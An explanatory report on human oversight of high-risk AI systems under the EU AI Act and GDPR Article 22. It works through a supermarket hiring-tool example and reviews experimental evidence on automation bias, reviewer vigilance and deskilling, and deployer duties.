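According to DIN, the German public could comment on prEN 18229-3 from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Normally the national standards bodies would then hold a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional, temporary procedure to speed up delayed AI standards. A draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. If this draft skips the vote, a weak test for automation bias that a researcher pointed out in September may be published before it is corrected.

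Providers need the standard in time to design their products before the December 2027 deadline, but writing it quickly could leave gaps. Products that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so poor designs that the first edition fails to rule out could pass until the second edition appears.

### Company design guidance

Companies wrote design rules for oversight before the AI Act existed, mainly for their own staff. Microsoft (2022) published version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard in June of that year. The Standard applies to all the company's AI systems and requires an impact assessment early in development, usually when a team is defining the product's purpose. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must revisit it at least once a year, whenever the team adds a new intended use, and before each new release stage. A separate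 goal on human oversight and control covers many of the same points as Article 14(4) of the AI Act, including when to override the system and the risk of over-relying on it.

The approval before development is stricter than anything in Article 14, which concerns the finished system. Checking early is also sensible, because a team can still choose a different kind of score if people cannot interpret the one it planned. A team that discovers the problem at the end will probably write a longer manual instead.

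That version is no longer current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announced that the company had "re-engineered" the standard during the year. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the revised rules cover models, platform services and applications separately, and combine baseline requirements with rules for particular scenarios that can be updated as risks and regulation change. This structure suits a company that sells both models and products built on them. As with other company promises, no outside authority enforces the rules.

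*Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter in the guidebook for product designers from Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR), asks designers to plan for when the AI gets something wrong. It asks them to work out when users will regard a low-confidence prediction as an error, and whether users can carry on with their task after a failure. For each error a design team finds, PAIR's worksheet has the team write down why the user thinks it is an error and what the user can do next. One suggested path is for the user to see the error, take control and complete the task. The worksheet also warns of "signal crashes", in which several monitoring systems raise alerts about one event and the user has to work out what happened. This warning is useful for anyone designing oversight that relies on alerts.

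Google's method works well when the error harms the user, who therefore notices it. In hiring, the error harms the applicant, and the recruiter may never learn of it. If the tool ranks a good warehouse worker 390th out of 400, the shortlist looks fine without her, so the recruiter sees no error and never reaches the worksheet's step of taking over. Article 14 is better suited to this case because it starts from risks to people's rights, including the rights of people who never use the system.

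### What makes oversight effective

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. The paper distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways of achieving this. People can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A provider should decide which of these its customers need. For example, a recruiter who has to take over from a system that scores CVs must still be able to judge CVs unaided, and to detect its errors she must also see the CV behind each score.

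The paper then breaks supervision into conditions that a designer can check. To monitor a system, overseers need the relevant information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practicable way to do so at that moment. These conditions are more useful than a general demand for a competent human because they show where a design fails. A recruiter who suspects the tool is wrong but needs her manager's permission to change a score lacks the authority to act, and a better explanation of the score would not solve that.

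*Keeping an Eye on AI* applies its framework to an invented tool that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Its speech recognition makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, and still more when the applicant is not a native English speaker, so some applicants get lower scores than they deserve. The hiring manager receives a warning when the audio is bad or the transcript has many errors, and can judge the applicant without the score. A technician watches averages across groups of applicants, and compliance officers assess whether the reported problems amount to unfairness. Either the technician or the compliance officers can stop the tool. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a hiring manager could not detect a penalty of a few points for non-native speakers from a single interview, but a technician could see it in the averages for a thousand.

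Filling in the template for this case revealed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave a problem to the other. The paper also tested the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The people who filled it in had co-written the paper, so these trials show that the template can reveal design flaws, but not that supervisors catch more errors in organisations that use it.

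Baum and Laux add the condition that the overseer be independent, meaning that she could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist who studies a scan before comparing her view with the software's marks meets this condition. A clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have learned from it what a dangerous patient looks like, which makes her less able to notice what it misses. When the person who runs the process must also supervise it, Baum and Laux want the design to show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

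An authority still has to find out whether a particular design works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers miss most errors. The other method is an experiment in which overseers use the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

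Experiments soon become time-consuming. Suppose the firm plants wrong scores in one file out of twenty, and a recruiter catches 28 of 40 wrong scores. That is 70%, but with only 40 errors her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. To encounter those 40 errors she has to read 800 files, which takes 40 hours at three minutes each. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff. In some cases there is no agreed right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness conflict.

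Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, to be run where the checklist leaves doubt. This is a reasonable compromise, but there is rarely any doubt about whether a system has a stop button. It would be better to require the experiment when the stakes are high, so that a provider selling to large employers would have to run it even if its system met every item on the checklist. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a provider could justify almost any design afterwards as the best possible. This is why the draft standard's heading on testing for automation bias matters. If the requirement under it includes a measurable result, authorities will be able to enforce it.

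### Worked example: 400 applications a day

The supermarket receives 400 applications a day, and a recruiter needs three minutes to read one properly, so reading them all takes 20 hours. If a recruiter can read attentively for six hours a day, the supermarket needs four recruiters. A single recruiter who had to approve all 400 in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and would soon be approving scores instead of reading CVs. The designer therefore has to either add reviewers or have them read only selected applications.

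Suppose the chain pays for one reviewer, who can read 120 files a day. The tool proposes 60 applicants for interview and 340 for rejection, and 17 of the rejections are mistakes. A sensible design spends her time on three groups of rejected applicants:

| Rejected applications | Number a day | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an alert, such as an unreadable layout | 40 | 5 |
| Files just below the cut-off score | 40 | 4 |
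| A random sample of the rest | 40 | about 1 |
| Files nobody reads | 220 | about 7 |

If she recognises every mistake she reads, she rescues about ten of the 17 applicants in six hours. She would need another 11 hours to read the remaining 220 rejections and rescue the other seven. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, so they would rescue fewer applicants.

The random sample is mainly for measuring the error rate, although it finds only one mistake in two hours of her time. The other two groups consist of unusual files, so she learns little from them about the ordinary rejections that nobody checks. After 20 working days the sample contains 800 files and about 25 mistakes, which is enough to estimate the error rate among those ordinary rejections at roughly 2 to 4%. If the rate rises after a software update, the chain will notice, whereas without the sample it would have only the tool's own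 alerts.

A serious drawback of selective review is that 220 people a day are turned down without anyone reading their applications. AESIA's advice to validate each action supports full review, as does Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, on fully automated decisions. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, so the chain could not safely assume that a ranking falls outside the rule. Unless one of Article 22's exceptions applied, it would be safer to hire the other reviewers.

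Having people review everything weakens the reason for buying the tool. Griesel and Matschak ask how a provider can meet such intensive oversight requirements in a product meant to save money by deciding autonomously. When four people read everything, the tool can still serve as a second reader and catch what they missed. The firm should hide the score until the reviewer has recorded her own verdict, and show it only where the two disagree. This keeps her judgement independent and shows her where to look again, but it saves the chain hardly any time.

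Whichever version the chain buys, the software firm can build safeguards into it. The tool can hold rejection letters for two days, which does applicants little harm and gives the reviewer time to act. It can refuse to release the day's letters until she has opened the files in the random sample. It can keep rejected applications until the vacancies have been filled, so that she can reinstate applicants. If she presses stop, no more letters go out, and every undecided application moves to a queue for people to read.

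The firm's design cannot supply the people to read that queue. Each day with the tool switched off adds 20 hours of reading, and a chain that kept only one recruiter would fall 14 hours further behind every day. The recruiter's manager would have a strong reason to switch the tool back on before anyone had found the fault. The firm's instructions should therefore state how many extra readers the chain would need if it stopped the tool, and the chain should know where to find them before it sends the first letter.

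## How well people catch an AI system's errors

The plan to have one reviewer check the supermarket's tool assumed that she would catch every mistake in the 120 files she read each day. Laws on human oversight assume only that people can supervise such systems effectively. Ben Green, a critic of these laws, has called this assumption "uninterrogated" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Researchers have since tested recruiters, bankers, radiologists, physicians and programmers, who missed many of the systems' errors and added their own by overriding correct outputs.

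An employer has to measure both kinds of mistake, because reducing one can increase the other. If the chain tells its recruiter to be more suspicious of the tool, she will probably catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct proposals. An experiment that measures only how many planted errors people catch misses the harm that suspicious reviewers do by rejecting correct proposals.

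### When review makes decisions more accurate

For yes-or-no decisions, three quantities determine whether a reviewer helps. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Overturning a wrong yes-or-no answer always gives the right one. Out of all decisions, she therefore corrects a share *e* × *h* and spoils a share (1 − *e*) × *f*, and her review helps only if

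*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong (*e*), and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors (*h*) but overrides 5% of the correct decisions (*f*). The tool alone makes 50 errors. The reviewer catches 30 of them and leaves 20, but she also overrides some of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 47.5 errors on average. The total rises to 67.5, which is 35% more errors than the tool makes alone.

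The same reviewer would be useful with a worse tool:

| Tool's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |

The reviewer breaks even when the tool's error rate is *f* / (*h* + *f*), or about 7.7%, where *h* is the share of errors she catches and *f* is the share of correct decisions she overrides. Below that rate she does more harm than good, although her skill has not changed. If the software firm cuts its tool's error rate from 10% to 5%, the chain needs a reviewer who catches the same share of errors but overrides fewer than 3.2% of correct decisions.

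The chain's error rates are a good argument for having its reviewer read selected files. Five of the 40 daily rejections with an alert were mistakes (12.5%), as were four of the 40 just below the cut-off score (10%), and she improves the decisions in both groups. Only about 3% of the other rejections were mistakes, so there she would add more errors than she removed. She should still read the daily random sample, but a colleague could confirm any decision she wants to change.

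Having people check selected files works only if the system's alerts or scores point to the files that are wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a system's accuracy alone how much of its work people will need to review.

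The formula also counts every error as equally bad. In the example with 5% errors, review is still worthwhile if each error the reviewer catches would have done about 1.6 times as much harm as each one she adds. That may well be true when she reads only rejections, because she rescues good applicants and her mistakes lead only to some wasted interviews. The condition is harder to meet when an output can take more than two values, since a reviewer may replace one wrong value with another.

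### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Most experiments do not report *h* and *f* separately. They compare the performance of people using AI with that of people working alone and, less often, with that of the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

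They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups' average scores as a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when people chose among fixed options, as a recruiter does.

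Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis of experiments with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and used AI agents to search for the studies and extract the data. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure rests on only 171 comparisons. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked just 30 at each stage, but such mistakes would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier result by chance.

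Two tasks from an older experiment help to explain the loss. People judged either whether hotel reviews were fake or what kind of bird a photograph showed, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so involving people raised errors from the AI's 27 per hundred to 31. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Errors fell from 27 to 10 per hundred, so people must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes, or 63%.

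Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Across the studies in their 2024 sample, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). This is a difficulty for oversight rules, because reviewers help most when the AI is worse than they are, and AI systems keep improving.

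In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, while they worked through written cases. Those with the model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those using ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained little from access to a model that outperformed them.

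These results measure average performance, and an employer may still be right to keep its reviewers if they stop rare but disastrous errors. An experiment with a few dozen cases per person would hardly ever include such an error.

### A test with recruiters and bankers

The best evidence on hiring comes from a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

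In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. No AI advised 460 of the professionals, while the fair model advised 474 and the generic model advised 477. All the professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

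Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model, but the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

But even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The professionals often overrode the model in favour of applicants they already preferred and went along with it when it shared their preferences, so they both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

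The experiment was artificial. Adding up numbers is not much like warehouse work, participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average, and a professional might reasonably doubt a model that predicts arithmetic performance from income and age. But the follow-up interviews suggest problems that real recruiters would also have. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, asked for guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. In January 2025, five months after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

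### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Psychologists first described automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them.

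Commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice, are easy to produce in an experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

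In some studies, experience gave more protection against AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' ratings did not change. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainee radiologists on malignant cases. Advanced trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones.

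People miss an AI system's errors only partly because the advice comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. People seem to have trouble rejecting confident advice from any source they believe to be competent.

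Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The readers' detection rate on these cases corresponds to *h* in the formula, so the supermarket would overestimate *h* if it based its estimate on how well its recruiters read CVs without the tool.

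Specialists are sometimes right to override an AI system. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on X-rays of children with brittle bones. On 86 occasions, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right on 76 of them, mostly because the AI had missed a fracture. Their judgments corrected 76 errors and added 10, as the formula requires. But in these cases several specialists agreed with one another, and the patients were unusual enough to mislead the tool.

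In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI instead of a colleague, but they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised too many false alarms for the second readers to correct them all.

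### Losing vigilance and losing skill

People who supervise a reliable system see mostly correct outputs, and their attention fades. One person quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then tested 36 people who supervised a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software by itself. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the visible checks fail, and one with a defect that passed them. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

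Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An employer therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they checked properly.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people and might differ in a larger study, though it fits the interviews.

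Loss of skill develops more slowly. Bainbridge's old worry that automation leaves people with less practice now has some direct evidence from medicine. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres began to use AI that highlights growths during colonoscopies. In examinations they did without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as only an early warning because the study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

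If the loss of skill is real, it threatens oversight. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If a company has good reviewers do nothing except approve a machine's work, they may gradually lose the skill it hired them for.

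### Time, training, explanations and warnings

People who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. More time probably helps, but by less than this difference suggests, because people who find a defect also need time to fix it. Still, people will probably miss defects if their employer sets a quota that leaves no time for careful reading.

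The evidence that training helps people catch an AI system's errors is weaker than its popularity suggests. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them then received a language model's advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free advice. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models after such training.

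Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explaining an AI system's answers had no significant effect, but their 2026 analysis associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. The kind of explanation probably matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists something to check against the image, whereas an explanation they cannot check may only make the answer more persuasive. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people failed to learn to disregard poor advice even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

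General warnings that an AI system is unreliable do little to stop people from following its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each piece of advice, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, the trial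 could not separate the cues' effects. The traffic light also depends on the rating models not making the same mistake as ChatGPT, and a green light on a wrong answer might be worse than no light.

Feedback also looks promising. After the first round of the coding experiment, participants saw how their programs had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%). Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, this result is the best support here for planting test errors in a reviewer's queue and telling her which ones she missed. The chain would have to plant errors regularly, because the effect of a visible failure wore off so quickly.

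Employers can also change the job so that people and AI handle different parts of a task. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results with this division of work than without it. Something else may explain the difference, but the finding suggests that a recruiter who phones borderline applicants to ask about missing qualifications would add more than one who rescores CVs the AI has already scored.

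### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experiments differ from real work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, a far higher share than in systems that hospitals use. Frequent errors should make radiologists more cautious, so they might miss an even larger share of errors in practice. But no patient depended on their answers, and people may take more care when one does. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

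The strongest workplace evidence, from a Swedish trial called MASAI, is encouraging. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% fewer readings. An interim analysis found the same rate of false positives in both groups, and the number of cancers that surfaced between screenings did not rise. The task suits supervision because a specialist can quickly check a spot the AI marks on an image. The trial shows that screening with AI support worked overall, but not how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

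*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors had a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring about copying, but it would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

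Some errors show up only across many cases, so an individual reviewer cannot detect them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians, who saw one patient at a time, could not have worked out those rates.

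People do notice problems that automated checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose operators ran 4,286 automated tests, yet the most productive way of finding silent failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The study concentrated on failures that the tests had missed, so the comparison is somewhat biased in favor of human checking. The operators now set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the product this way, with no coding allowed. The supermarket could do the same by submitting an application under an invented name and following it until the letter arrives.

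## Duties on organisations that use AI systems

A software firm can build a delay and a stop button into its hiring tool, but a supermarket chain that buys the tool decides who uses these features, how much time that person gets and whether she may disagree with its results. Article 26 of the AI Act regulates these choices for deployers of high-risk systems. It will apply to the chain from December 2027 and is much less detailed than the rules on design.

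### Running a high-risk system under Article 26

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the chain, competence should at least mean that its recruiter can judge a warehouse CV without the tool. She needs training to know which CV layouts the tool misreads, and authority to reinstate an applicant without asking her manager. Support ought to include time, because a recruiter with 72 seconds for each file can hardly use her competence, training or authority. But Article 26 does not mention time, and the Act does not define what is "necessary".

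The chain must also follow the firm's instructions for use. Article 26(3) leaves the chain free to organise its own staff when it carries out the oversight measures the firm has indicated, so the strictness of the duty depends a good deal on how specific the instructions are. If they call for one trained reader per 120 files, a chain with one reader for 400 files breaks the rule, but if they recommend only "careful human review", almost any arrangement complies. Both companies have a reason to prefer vaguer instructions, since these make the tool look cheaper to run.

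If the chain controls the data that goes into the tool, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it uses the tool on its own employees too, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that its provider has failed to register in the EU database.

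If the chain has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and alert the firm and the national authority. This duty gives the chain some reason not to look for problems, because it will sooner or later find one if it reads a random sample of rejections every day, but can truthfully report that it knows of none if it never checks. Deployers do have to monitor their systems, but on the basis of the provider's instructions, so this duty also depends on the manual.

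### AI literacy and impact assessments

Organisations that use AI systems of any class have had a duty to train people since February 2025, under Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. The article originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Since the 2026 amendment, they must only take measures to support the development of that literacy. An employer who sent round a training video that nobody watched would probably have failed the old test, but could argue that the video counts as a measure under the new one.

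The amendment matters less for the recruiter who checks the hiring tool than for a colleague who uses an ordinary chatbot to write job advertisements. Article 26 will still require the chain to give the recruiter the necessary training, but it does not cover the chatbot. The amendment softens the duty, but it also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that used the hiring tool to recruit gardeners would have to do this assessment, but the supermarket would not. The duty depends more on the type of employer than on the harm, since an applicant whom the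 tool wrongly rejects loses a job either way.

The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect and what harm they risk. It would also have to explain how its staff will oversee the tool and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office. The 2026 amendment lets it reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The chain would probably still need to do that GDPR assessment.

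Article 27 has two significant gaps. The council must describe its oversight but need not show that the oversight works, and it may start using the tool without the authority's approval.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR has limited automated decisions since 2018, and its limits apply regardless of a system's risk class under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human,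 give their view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule if one computed a score and another made the decision. After a bank refused somebody a loan because of information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the person asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the banks made the decisions.

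In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in C-634/21, the credit-score case that Baum and Laux cite. It held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice also saw that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not computed.

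The judgment does not apply directly to the hiring tool. SCHUFA computed scores for its own business, whereas the software firm would normally process CVs on the chain's behalf. That makes the chain responsible under the GDPR for both the scores and their use. If the recruiter draws strongly on the scores, the chain may well have made an automated decision even though she clicks "reject" herself.

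The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and the share of proposals that a reviewer accepts is a poor guide to how strongly she relies on the tool. In the earlier example, the tool proposed 340 rejections a day, of which 17 were mistakes. A perfect reviewer would let 95% of them stand, the chain's reviewer let about 97% stand, and one who never opened a file would let them all stand. A regulator would learn more from how long the reviewer spent on each file and whether she recorded her own view before she saw the score.

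*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how four Uber drivers challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

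The chain might instead rely on the exception for contracts. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need a fully automated first sift. The chain receives 400 a day, which four recruiters could read, so it would struggle to show that automation was necessary.

### The reform of Article 22

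The European Commission proposed to relax that test in November 2025, in a reform of data law separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The proposal would have turned Article 22 into a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. It would also have let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The chain would then no longer have had to explain why four recruiters could not do the job. The Commission says the whole package would simplify the rules and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

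European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in hiring and credit, with human intervention as a formality (EDRi, 2026). Its policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could justify automation merely by building its service around it. That objection seems right, because a necessity test does little to restrain a company that can pass it through its own design choices.

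Article 22 has not changed so far. The member states' governments dropped the rewrite from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026). A June working paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no planned changes to the GDPR on automated decisions. The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). The rewrite could still return, because negotiations on the final text can begin only when Parliament has adopted its own position, which it had not done by late November according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

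Other parts of the reform could weaken Article 22 without changing its wording. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposals to four workplace cases that had led to successful claims or enforcement. They concluded that workers would have found it harder to get the evidence, because an employer could refuse a request for personal data on the ground that the worker wanted it for an employment dispute.

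### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to buy. When the tool does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the output. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that agencies can then "shirk accountability for any harms that result". An employer who adds a reviewer only to avoid Article 22 creates roughly the problem Green describes.

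Wilson and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. Companies therefore had an incentive to put a "human in the loop" on paper without specifying what that person did.

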